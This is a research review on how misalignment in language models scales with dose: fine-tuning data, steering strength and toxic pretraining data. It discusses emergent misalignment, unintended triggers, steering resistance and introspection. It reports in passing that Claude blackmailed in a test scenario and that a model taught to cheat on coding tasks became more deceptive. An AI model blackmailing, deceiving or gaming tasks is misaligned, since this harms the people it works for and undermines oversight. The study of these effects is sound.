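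With only 5% bad data, whether code or health advice, this feature was already substantially more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers. The feature may have begun to raise the odds of a misaligned answer from a very low starting point. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. The feature may therefore give early warning of bad behaviour without showing what kind to expect.

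### When clean data hide the behaviour

Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so their clean data resembled the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. This test alone would suggest that a small amount of clean conversation had prevented broad misalignment.

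They then asked the same questions but added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string inside a code template. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure share 20% | Insecure share 90% | 90%, without the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 25.0% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | below 2.1% |

Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. In GPT-4o, most of the rise in misalignment came before the share of insecure code reached 20%, and going from 20% to 90% added less than 3 percentage points.

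The Bayesian argument about clean documents and backdoors also suggests why the two curves differ. Suppose that each bad example adds *u* to the log-odds of a misaligned answer and each clean example subtracts *d*. With *B* bad and *G* clean examples:

log-odds = *b* + *uB* − *dG*

If the total number of examples is fixed at *N* and a share *q* of them is bad, the log-odds become *b* − *dN* + (*u* + *d*)*Nq*. They rise linearly with *q*, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

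As with backdoors, clean examples should counteract the behaviour only in the contexts they cover. If the clean examples are ordinary conversations, *d* should be large in the standard test and close to zero inside a code template, where only the number of bad examples would matter. The template has in effect become an unintended trigger. The curve is nearly flat above 20%, which suggests that *u* also shrinks as bad examples accumulate, as it does for examples in a prompt.

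Mixing in clean data can also limit misalignment to prompts that share a feature with the bad data, even when the clean and bad data closely resemble each other. Dubiński and colleagues generated 6,000 recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip.

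Training on clean conversations after the insecure code left less misalignment than mixing the two. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the code template, about ten times the rate without the template.

Averaging over questions also hides curves of different shapes. The average over all eight questions rose with the share of insecure code, but when GPT-4o was offered one wish in a prompt using the code template, its misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share and then became rarer. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. For other questions, insecure code had no effect up to some share and then an abrupt one.

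### How misalignment develops during training

Schreiber and Goldstein followed the effect through training. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and GPT-4o on insecure code. Each open model made a single pass through 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which takes about 40 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint roughly every five steps. (OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give access to checkpoints.)

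At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code.

By this standard, only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. Three more did so in one run. For each of the seven misaligned runs, the table gives the last step at which the difference was not yet significant, along with how many examples the model had seen by then (at 128 per step) and how much of the insecure-coding task it had learned.

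| Run | Last "safe" step | Examples seen | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 1,024 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 4,608 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | 3,072 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | 1,536 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 4,096 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 3,584 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning early. Their definition of a safe step can make misalignment appear to start later than it does, because a difference can exist before it is statistically significant. But in the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply, so the significance test does not fully explain the delay in that run.

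The delay was much shorter when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training progress, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task while keeping normal alignment. Truthfulness sometimes declined even earlier. In one Llama-3.1-70B run on insecure code, answers to factual questions became less truthful by step 12, before the model had learned any measurable part of the coding task.

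### More steps or more examples?

No open model in these runs saw any example twice, although the word "overtrained" suggests repeated training on the same examples. Between steps 8 and 36, the number of updates and the number of examples seen both grew 4.5-fold, so the experiment can't show whether misalignment came from continued updating or from the additional insecure code.

The learning rate matters too, as it did for backdoors. When GPT-4o was trained on the same code at 3% of the default learning rate, it kept 98% of its task performance, but its alignment gap from the secure control shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

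Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, came closer to separating the effect of the number of training steps from that of the number of examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They also fine-tuned it on small subsets, either going through each subset once or repeating it to match the number of updates in the full run. They chose the subsets by estimating each example's influence, comparing the weight changes it would cause with those that would make misaligned answers more likely. The update counts in the table are based on their batch size of 16.

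| Training data | Different examples | Updates | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 5,900 | 369 | about 45% |
| Random 5%, once | 295 | 18 | slightly more than the full set |
| 1%, once | 59 | 4 | few |
| Most influential 1%, repeated | 59 | 369 | most of the full effect |
| Least influential 1%, repeated | 59 | 369 | barely any increase |

Training on 59 well-chosen examples had little effect after 4 updates but nearly the full effect after 369, so the number of updates matters even without new examples. Part of this difference comes from the learning rate, which rose gradually over the first ten updates and so never reached its maximum in the 4-update run. More updates are not enough on their own, because repeating the 59 least influential examples did almost nothing. Misalignment was flat or falling over most of the range of example counts, and beyond a few hundred examples,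 adding more bad advice slightly reduced it.

Harmful examples also differ in how much misalignment they cause, so a simple count is an imperfect measure of dose. Training on the tenth of the data estimated to be most influential produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than training on a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less. An independent classifier had judged all of the examples harmful. The influential ones tended to be more plainly wrong and more overconfident, but neither property predicted the effect as well as the influence estimates.

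If the same holds for insecure code, the late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein observed was probably due more to the number and size of updates than to the amount of code. This is only a guess, since the advice data generalised far more readily than the insecure code did.

### A sudden change or a smooth one?

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported a sudden change during training. They used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, in which the matrix *BA* is one column multiplied by one row. It can only add multiples of a single direction, the column *B*, to a layer's output. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The same paper describes work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour changed well after the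 gradient, which determines the size of each update, had peaked. The weights and behaviour therefore need not change sharply at the same time.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same signs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice. To find when the adapter changes direction, they subtracted its vector at a given step from its vectors five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine similarity between the two differences is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has turned back on itself. The similarity jumped near step 200 in the first phase of training but not in later phases. The gradient showed no clear peak except one near step 200, which they considered spurious. They concluded that these signs do not reliably track misaligned behaviour.

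They also alternated phases of bad and good advice. At first the model seemed to recover after only about 40 good examples and to stay aligned through another phase of bad ones. But the good answers in their dataset were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again, so the original curve had partly measured a change in the form of the answers.

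The control by Rao and colleagues casts some doubt on other fast recoveries. Wang and colleagues had reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The control does not refute this result, because it used a different model and different data, but it shows that a fast recovery can reflect a superficial feature of the examples.

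*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plots misalignment against the final loss on the narrow task instead of the number of training steps. This loss is the cross-entropy on the training subject, so it falls as the model learns to imitate the bad answers. In most of the experiments, misalignment rose smoothly as the loss fell, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. If the relation were exactly logarithmic, every halving of the loss would add the same amount of misalignment.

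They also tried several learning-rate schedules when fine-tuning on risky financial advice, some that fell smoothly and others that rose and fell in cycles. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same or a lower loss. On this evidence, loss is a better measure of dose than the number of steps, because it combines the effects of steps, learning rate and data.

Misalignment can rise smoothly as loss falls but appear to jump when plotted against training steps. Suppose it rises by 10 percentage points each time the loss halves. If the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over 200 steps and then to 0.1 over the next 20, misalignment rises by 10 points in the first 200 steps and by 20 points in the last 20. On a graph against steps this would look like a threshold, even though the relation between loss and misalignment stayed the same.

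That does not reconcile Zhang and colleagues with Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that models could learn almost the whole coding task with no detectable misalignment. The kind of data is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues got their clearest curve from bad financial advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared early in training on bad medical advice. Bad advice seems to generalise as the model learns it, while insecure code often generalises late or not at all.

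### Why studies disagree about small models

Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent misalignment from insecure code in any model below 200 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues reported that 40% of answers from models with 14 billion parameters were misaligned, and they also experimented with models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned 11 models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on bad advice, and all of them became misaligned.

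The disagreement again comes mainly from the difference between code and advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after bad medical advice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, with two passes through 1,000 examples in each run. There, 4% of answers were misaligned after insecure code and 29% after subtly wrong professional advice. The model's activations had moved about equally far along the main direction of change in both runs, so the lower rate after code was not simply due to the model changing less.

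Advice data also resembles the test questions more closely. Of the 44 questions that Paulo and colleagues took from earlier studies, 16 concern dangers such as burning oil or a child who may have swallowed a battery. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice can fail many of these questions without any broad change of character. As one would expect, models misbehaved on them most often. Questions about power, politics or the model's opinion of humanity are a stricter test of broad misalignment.

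The studies also define misalignment differently. Schreiber and Goldstein required a significant difference from a secure-code control in two separate runs, whereas most others report the share of answers below a fixed score. A rate of 4% can therefore count as misalignment by one standard but not by the other. Models trained on code also tend to answer ordinary questions with code, and graders usually exclude these answers or treat them as harmless.

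Model size may still matter within a given dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein found that size correlated with misalignment at 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The code result is based on 13 models, and the few largest could account for it. An earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters found the opposite trend, though it was not significant. The claim that larger models generalise more readily from insecure code is safer than the claim that small models do not generalise from it at all.

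### Does training select a persona or erode alignment?

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to a shared persona. During pretraining, a model learns to write in the voices of many characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens whichever characters would give such answers, because this lowers the loss, and the model takes on their other traits too.

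On this account, misbehaviour in unrelated subjects has a common cause, so it should increase in all of them together. If each bad example adds to the persona's log-odds, misbehaviour should follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply. A feature that represents the persona should also become more active before misbehaviour is common, as the toxic persona feature did.

The rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the alignment that earlier training produced. In a simple version, each update destroys a fixed fraction *k* of the remaining alignment, so after *t* updates the model has lost 1 − (1 − *k*)^*t* of the original amount. With *k* = 5%, it has lost 40% after 10 updates and 87% after 40. The curve is steepest at the start and then levels off. If this explanation is right, harmless data should produce the same curve, and the share of harmful examples should hardly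 matter when the total number is fixed.

The measured curves do not fit this simple version. Misalignment increased strongly with the share of bad data in several experiments of fixed size, and insecure code took effect late. However, erosion could also produce a late onset if it steadily lowered the log-odds of an aligned answer instead of directly destroying a fraction of alignment. Misaligned answers would then stay rare for a while and increase quickly afterwards, as they would under the persona account. The shape of a single curve therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, and comparisons between models and datasets are stronger evidence.

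Schreiber and Goldstein favour erosion because models that began better aligned lost more alignment during training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But a model's initial alignment did not predict how much worse the effect of insecure code was than that of secure code (−0.15). These results are evidence that fine-tuning in general erodes alignment, but they do not explain the particular effect of insecure code.

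Harmless data can cause some misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. When the models were asked Betley and colleagues' questions, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers were misaligned, respectively. Gupta and colleagues note that these results are consistent with erosion, a persona or a general loss of ability. Since harmless data can produce rates near 5%, a similar rate after training on harmful data is weak evidence of an effect specific to the harm.

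Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning misaligns a model only by removing its safety training. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version, which is hard to explain if losing safety training is the whole effect. In reinforcement learning experiments with o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. However, both models without safety training had still learned to be helpful assistants, so they had some good behaviour to lose.

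Zhang and colleagues compared seven fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions on 320 questions about harm. All seven differed significantly, although scores on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.30. Some of the behaviour may come from pretraining, but the models did not simply return to their pretrained state, as they should have if erosion merely uncovered it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that fine-tuning reaches general misalignment more efficiently and more stably than misalignment confined to the training subject. This is evidence for a shared cause, because a model that becomes generally harmful more easily than it learns to give bad advice in only one field probably already has some way of representing general harm.

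Both explanations may be partly right. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues compared the features of four open models before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. Features for deception, manipulation and the personas in jailbreak prompts became more active, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering with single features could misalign a normal model or restore a misaligned one, though a later section discusses how much this shows about what the model does by itself. Measuring the behaviour and both groups of features at each dose would show whether the personas strengthen before or after the assistant's identity weakens.

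## Why do some curves rise and then fall?

A response can fall beyond some dose for at least four reasons. A large push may disrupt the model's overall processing, and researchers may leave the resulting gibberish out of their count. A stronger push may also bring out a different behaviour, or the model may correct itself partway through an answer. In most of these cases the push still steers the model towards the target behaviour, so a falling curve is poor evidence that the model lacks the disposition.

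### Activations outside the normal range

Training adjusts each layer to the activations it usually receives. A large steering vector produces activations that rarely or never occurred in training, and later layers may process them badly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues described the limiting case, in which the vector is so large that the prompt no longer affects the output.

The expression of a whole trait can decline well before that limit. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours of five kinds: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, character types such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and styles such as double spacing. They used steering coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers separately for trait expression, coherence and relevance.

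Trait scores usually peaked at low to moderate steering coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A few behaviours, mostly stylistic, benefited from stronger steering, perhaps because features such as double spacing can persist in incoherent text.

The ranking of the other kinds of behaviour is less clear. In the analysis of coefficients, character types had some of the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. But in a later comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering, misaligned behaviours 71.3 and character types only 67.1. Public figures did worst in both analyses, but the rankings otherwise differ, and Bas and Novak don't reconcile them. The 90.8 also means little without the unsteered score, since chatbots are presumably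 agreeable and conscientious by default.

Where the peak falls depends partly on the quality of the steering vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from many examples kept giving better results at higher ones. Averaging over more examples removes noise from the vector, so steering at a given strength disturbs the model less in irrelevant ways. Two researchers using different vectors could therefore find different peaks for the same behaviour in the same model.

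In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found a similar trade-off in 13 models that summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The summaries' focus on a chosen topic increased up to a steering strength of 2 but was lower at 5, where the text had degraded. They tested no strength between 2 and 5, so the peak could lie anywhere from 1.5 to 5. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

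Steering Llama 8B towards toxicity did not make its summaries more toxic below a strength of 2, but their quality was already falling above 1. Braun and colleagues suggest that the strengths needed to produce toxic text push the activations so far from their usual range that they bypass the safety training.

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, studied how nine models with up to 3 billion parameters respond to emotion vectors. The steering strength, measured as the vector's length relative to the activation's, ranged from 0.5% to 5%. Jeong added the vector at every layer, so the total change exceeded these percentages.

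Jeong names three points on each curve: a flip point, where the behaviour changes, a sweet spot, where steering works best, and a collapse point, where the text breaks down. Jeong gives a figure only for GPT-2's flip point. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression towards calm, a separate classifier's probability of anger dropped from 94.5% at a strength of 0.01 to 4.1% at 0.02, while its probability of joy rose from 0.1% to 52.7%. The shift may be this abrupt partly because Jeong always took the most probable token, which means a small change in one token's score could change the rest of the text.

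A strength of 0.005 was a safe starting point in all nine models, but at 0.05 GPT-2 remained coherent while Llama-3.2 3B produced gibberish. A strength that makes one model collapse can therefore be moderate for another, even when researchers scale the vector to the size of the activations.

Researchers can test whether general disruption explains a fall by repeating the sweep with random vectors of the same length. If coherence collapses at about the same strength, the size of the push probably caused the fall. They can also use a prompt to produce part of the effect, so that less steering is needed. Braun and colleagues combined prompting with steering in Llama 3B and got large increases in toxicity at moderate strengths, which steering alone did not achieve. The model could evidently write toxic summaries, although the curve for steering alone showed little evidence of this.

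They also tried turning off steering for any token whose activation was already further along the target direction than the average positive example. In Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the intended effect.

### Answers that drop out of the count

Many studies count an answer only if it is coherent. This keeps gibberish from passing as a trait, but it can also create a peak. Suppose that researchers collect 1,000 answers at each strength:

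| Strength | Readable answers | Readable answers with the trait | As a share of all answers | As a share of readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 950 | 285 | 28.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 800 | 480 | 48% | 60% |
| 3 | 400 | 320 | 32% | 80% |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 9% | 90% |

The behavior peaks at a strength of 2 as a share of all answers, but keeps rising as a share of readable answers. Both columns describe the same experiment, and a paper that printed only one would mislead readers.

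The unreadable answers also make the share with the trait uncertain. At a strength of 3, it would be 32% if none of the 600 unreadable answers were counted as having the trait and 92% if all of them were. At a strength of 2, the range is 48% to 68%. Since the ranges overlap, the counts alone can't show whether the tendency became weaker.

Dividing by the number of readable answers can mislead in the other direction, because the answers that remain readable may be the ones that steering affected least. Suppose 500 questions are easy to steer and 500 are hard. At a strength of 2, every answer is readable, and the trait appears in 400 answers in the easy group and 25 in the hard group, or 42.5% overall. At a strength of 3, only 50 answers in the easy group are still readable, and all of them show the trait. All 500 in the hard group are still readable, and 50 show it. The overall share of readable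 answers with the trait has fallen to 100 out of 550, or 18%, although the share rose from 80% to 100% in the easy group and from 5% to 10% in the hard group.

Researchers can detect this by tracking the same questions across doses and reporting the number of readable answers alongside both shares. Bas and Novak averaged their trait scores without first removing incoherent answers, so this kind of filter doesn't explain their peaks. But a judge will probably give an incoherent answer a low score for most traits, which has a similar effect.

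The measure of coherence matters too. Jeong used perplexity, calculated with a separate language model. The table shows the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Jeong's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | repetitive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 | incoherent |
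| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | incoherent |

Gemma-3 repeated words such as "contentment", which made its text easy to predict. Filtering out only high-perplexity answers would leave this text in, and it would count as a strong expression of the emotion. Perplexity also fell by a larger factor in Gemma-2 than in Gemma-3, though Jeong classed only Gemma-3 as repetitive. Perplexity alone therefore can't distinguish fluent answers from repetitive ones, so someone has to read them.

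### A different behaviour takes over

A stronger push can also replace the target behaviour with another one while the text remains readable. As with single tokens, if a push favours mild criticism but favours insults even more, mild criticism will become more common at first and then less common as insults replace it.

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured how emotion vectors affect blackmail by Claude. According to Jeong's summary, steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. These figures don't show the shape of the curve. Blackmail requires a plan and a credible threat, so steering even more strongly towards "desperate" might produce pleading instead. The measured rate would then fall even as the model's answers became more desperate.

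In the summarisation experiments, strong steering first made the models invent facts that suited the target. Summaries steered towards positive sentiment sometimes described happy events not in the source. The repetition appeared at still larger strengths. A measure of positive sentiment would rise during the first stage, while a count of *accurate* positive summaries could already be falling.

The new behaviour can be a switch to another language. In Jeong's experiments with Qwen2.5, strengths of 0.03 or more produced Chinese words that fitted the emotion, such as "invade" for hostility and "finally arrived" for happiness. A classifier that works only in English could record a decline in hostility at these strengths. Jeong observed this switch for four emotions in one family of models.

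Researchers can test why a curve falls by classifying every answer at each dose, including those without the target behaviour. If another behaviour has taken over, its share should rise as the target's share falls, and most answers should still be readable. If general disruption is the cause, the answers that no longer show the target behaviour should mostly be gibberish.

### Can a model detect that it is being steered?

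A model might also counteract steering after detecting it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report a steering vector. He told each model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. The vectors represented 50 words, such as "dust" and "poetry". An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported detecting a thought before mentioning the word, and identified the thought correctly.

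Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually didn't report weaker injections, and the injected concept dominated its answers after stronger ones. After a strong injection of "dust", for instance, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

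The detection curve rises and then falls for more than one reason. At high strengths, the model talks about the concept instead of reporting it, and at still higher strengths its text becomes garbled and fails the coherence requirement. A low success rate at high strength therefore doesn't mean that the model has less information about the injection.

Lindsey checked whether the vectors just made the model more likely to say yes. He injected them while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random vectors were harder to detect. They had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

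The same check gave a different result in a smaller model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured the score of "YES" minus the score of "NO". After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "NO", its apparent accuracy reached 97.3% for strong injections at the earliest layer. But the same injections shifted the score difference by almost the same amount on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater (3.22 units) as on the detection question (3.19 units). Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

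Llama did better on tasks that a general shift towards "YES" could not solve. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers. The model therefore had some information about the injections, even though its yes-or-no answers did not reveal it.

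Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such reports are about. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. This suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than injection specifically.

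*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the view that detection is more than a bias towards "yes". Gemma 3 27B reported injected concepts at a modest rate and made no false reports. The researchers traced these reports to features in earlier layers that responded more strongly as the injection grew and suppressed features in later layers that normally promote the answer "No". For some pairs of concepts, the model also detected steering in both directions along the difference between them. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed towards "yes", at most one of the two directions should have worked.

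The same experiments show that a model can have more information about a push than it reports. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection at a strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma's training as an assistant had apparently taught it to deny having thoughts. But before that training, it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

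The objection from Singh and colleagues matters for claims about introspection, but much less for explaining an overshoot, because a model that detects only that its text has become strange could still change course. To explain the curve, we need to know whether the model does change course, and at which strengths.

### Recovery in mid-answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a steered model sometimes interrupts itself and returns to the question. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering the models towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

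Of Llama-3.3-70B's steered answers, 7.4% contained a restart and 3.8% contained a restart that improved on the first attempt. In the four smaller models, the second figure was below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. These figures include only explicit restarts, so an answer that drifted back to the subject without comment would not count.

Recovery seemed most common at intermediate strengths. McKenzie and colleagues tested ten strengths around a threshold, defined as the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Successful recoveries peaked at 1.0% of answers, slightly below the threshold. A plausible explanation is that there was little to correct at low strengths, and the text was too repetitive at high strengths for a correction to work. But each point is based on about 226 answers, so the peak amounts to about two recoveries and could easily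 be chance.

Another experiment helps show what triggers the recovery. The researchers gave the beginning of a steered answer to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Under steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded. The model can therefore restart just from reading its own irrelevant text, without detecting the steering vector.

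In the other experiment, the steered model continued from different beginnings. It scored 8.7 with no prepared text and 30.4 after a passage of ordinary, relevant text, while the text that followed its own corrections scored 54.5. The relevant passage accounts for only about half of the improvement, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal resistance. Selection may also explain part of it, because they used only episodes in which the later attempt was better than the first.

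Explicit recovery can hardly explain a large overshoot. It occurred in at most a few percent of answers, so it could lower the response by only a few percentage points. If it does become rarer at high strengths, it would also cause a dip while the curve is rising rather than a fall at the end. Recovery could have a larger effect when the prompt encourages it. An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the rate of successful recovery in Llama-3.3-70B from 3.8% to 14.8%.

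The model may also silently counteract the injection. Hahami and colleagues found that the effect of an injection on Llama's activations shrank in the layers after it. This would weaken the response at every strength, but it would produce a peak only if the counteraction grew faster than the injection, which their experiments don't show.

Researchers can test whether resistance causes the fall by disabling it and seeing whether that part of the curve goes back up. McKenzie and colleagues set 26 features associated with self-correction to zero, which reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%. Doing the same to random features that were about equally active did not reduce successful recoveries. They ran these tests only near the threshold strength, so the effect on the rest of the curve is unknown.

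### More toxic data, less toxic answers

A peak or trough can also appear when the dose is training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They raised the share of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

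Without further intervention, toxicity rose with the dose of 4chan data up to 20%. On one test, scored from 0 to 100, it went from 41.4 with no 4chan data to 49.5 with 10%. But when Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity, the version with 10% was the least toxic. Under weak steering it scored 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the version trained only on filtered text. Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the version without 4chan data.

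The advantage did not come simply from greater damage to the model. Weak steering of the 10% version gave less toxicity than strong steering of the clean one (16.3 against 19.8) and a lower cross-entropy on ordinary text (2.65 against 2.88). Strong steering cut the 10% version's toxicity to 2.6 but raised its cross-entropy to 3.23.

Training the finished models to be less toxic gave troughs at a slightly higher dose:

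| Share of 4chan data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| Toxicity after direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.3 |

The fine-tuning scores differ by less than two points, so that trough could be noise. The one for preference optimisation is much deeper.

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept. If the cosine is 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of the other concept. They propose that when a model has seen little toxic text, its toxicity direction overlaps heavily with those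 of other concepts, which makes it hard to suppress toxicity without affecting them.

They tested the idea on a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. As they added data for a rare feature, its entanglement fell towards the other features' average. They also trained probes on OLMo-1B's attention heads to recognise toxic text. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher when the model was trained with 25% 4chan data than with none, and more heads had high accuracy. This fits the explanation, although the probes don't measure entanglement directly.

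Lower entanglement can explain why toxicity after steering first falls, but not why it later rises. The models kept getting better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan data increased, so steering should have kept working better too if only representation mattered. Two effects may be competing. More toxic data strengthens the tendency that steering has to suppress, while each addition improves the representation by less. Toxicity would then be lowest at the share of toxic data where the two effects balance, which would depend on the strength and method of the detoxification as well as on the model's own tendency.

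## Is a threshold in the model or in the measurement?

A threshold can be in either the model or the measurement. Scoring, decoding and sampling can each make a smooth change in a model look sudden, and averaging can turn many sudden changes into a gentle curve. The shape of a single curve therefore rarely shows whether the model itself has a threshold, but further tests can.

### When every token has to be right

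The debate began with model size as the dose. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers.

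Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^50.

| Accuracy per token | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.001% | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 95% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% leaves the success rate near zero, but raising it from 90% to 99% increases the success rate from 0.5% to about 60%.

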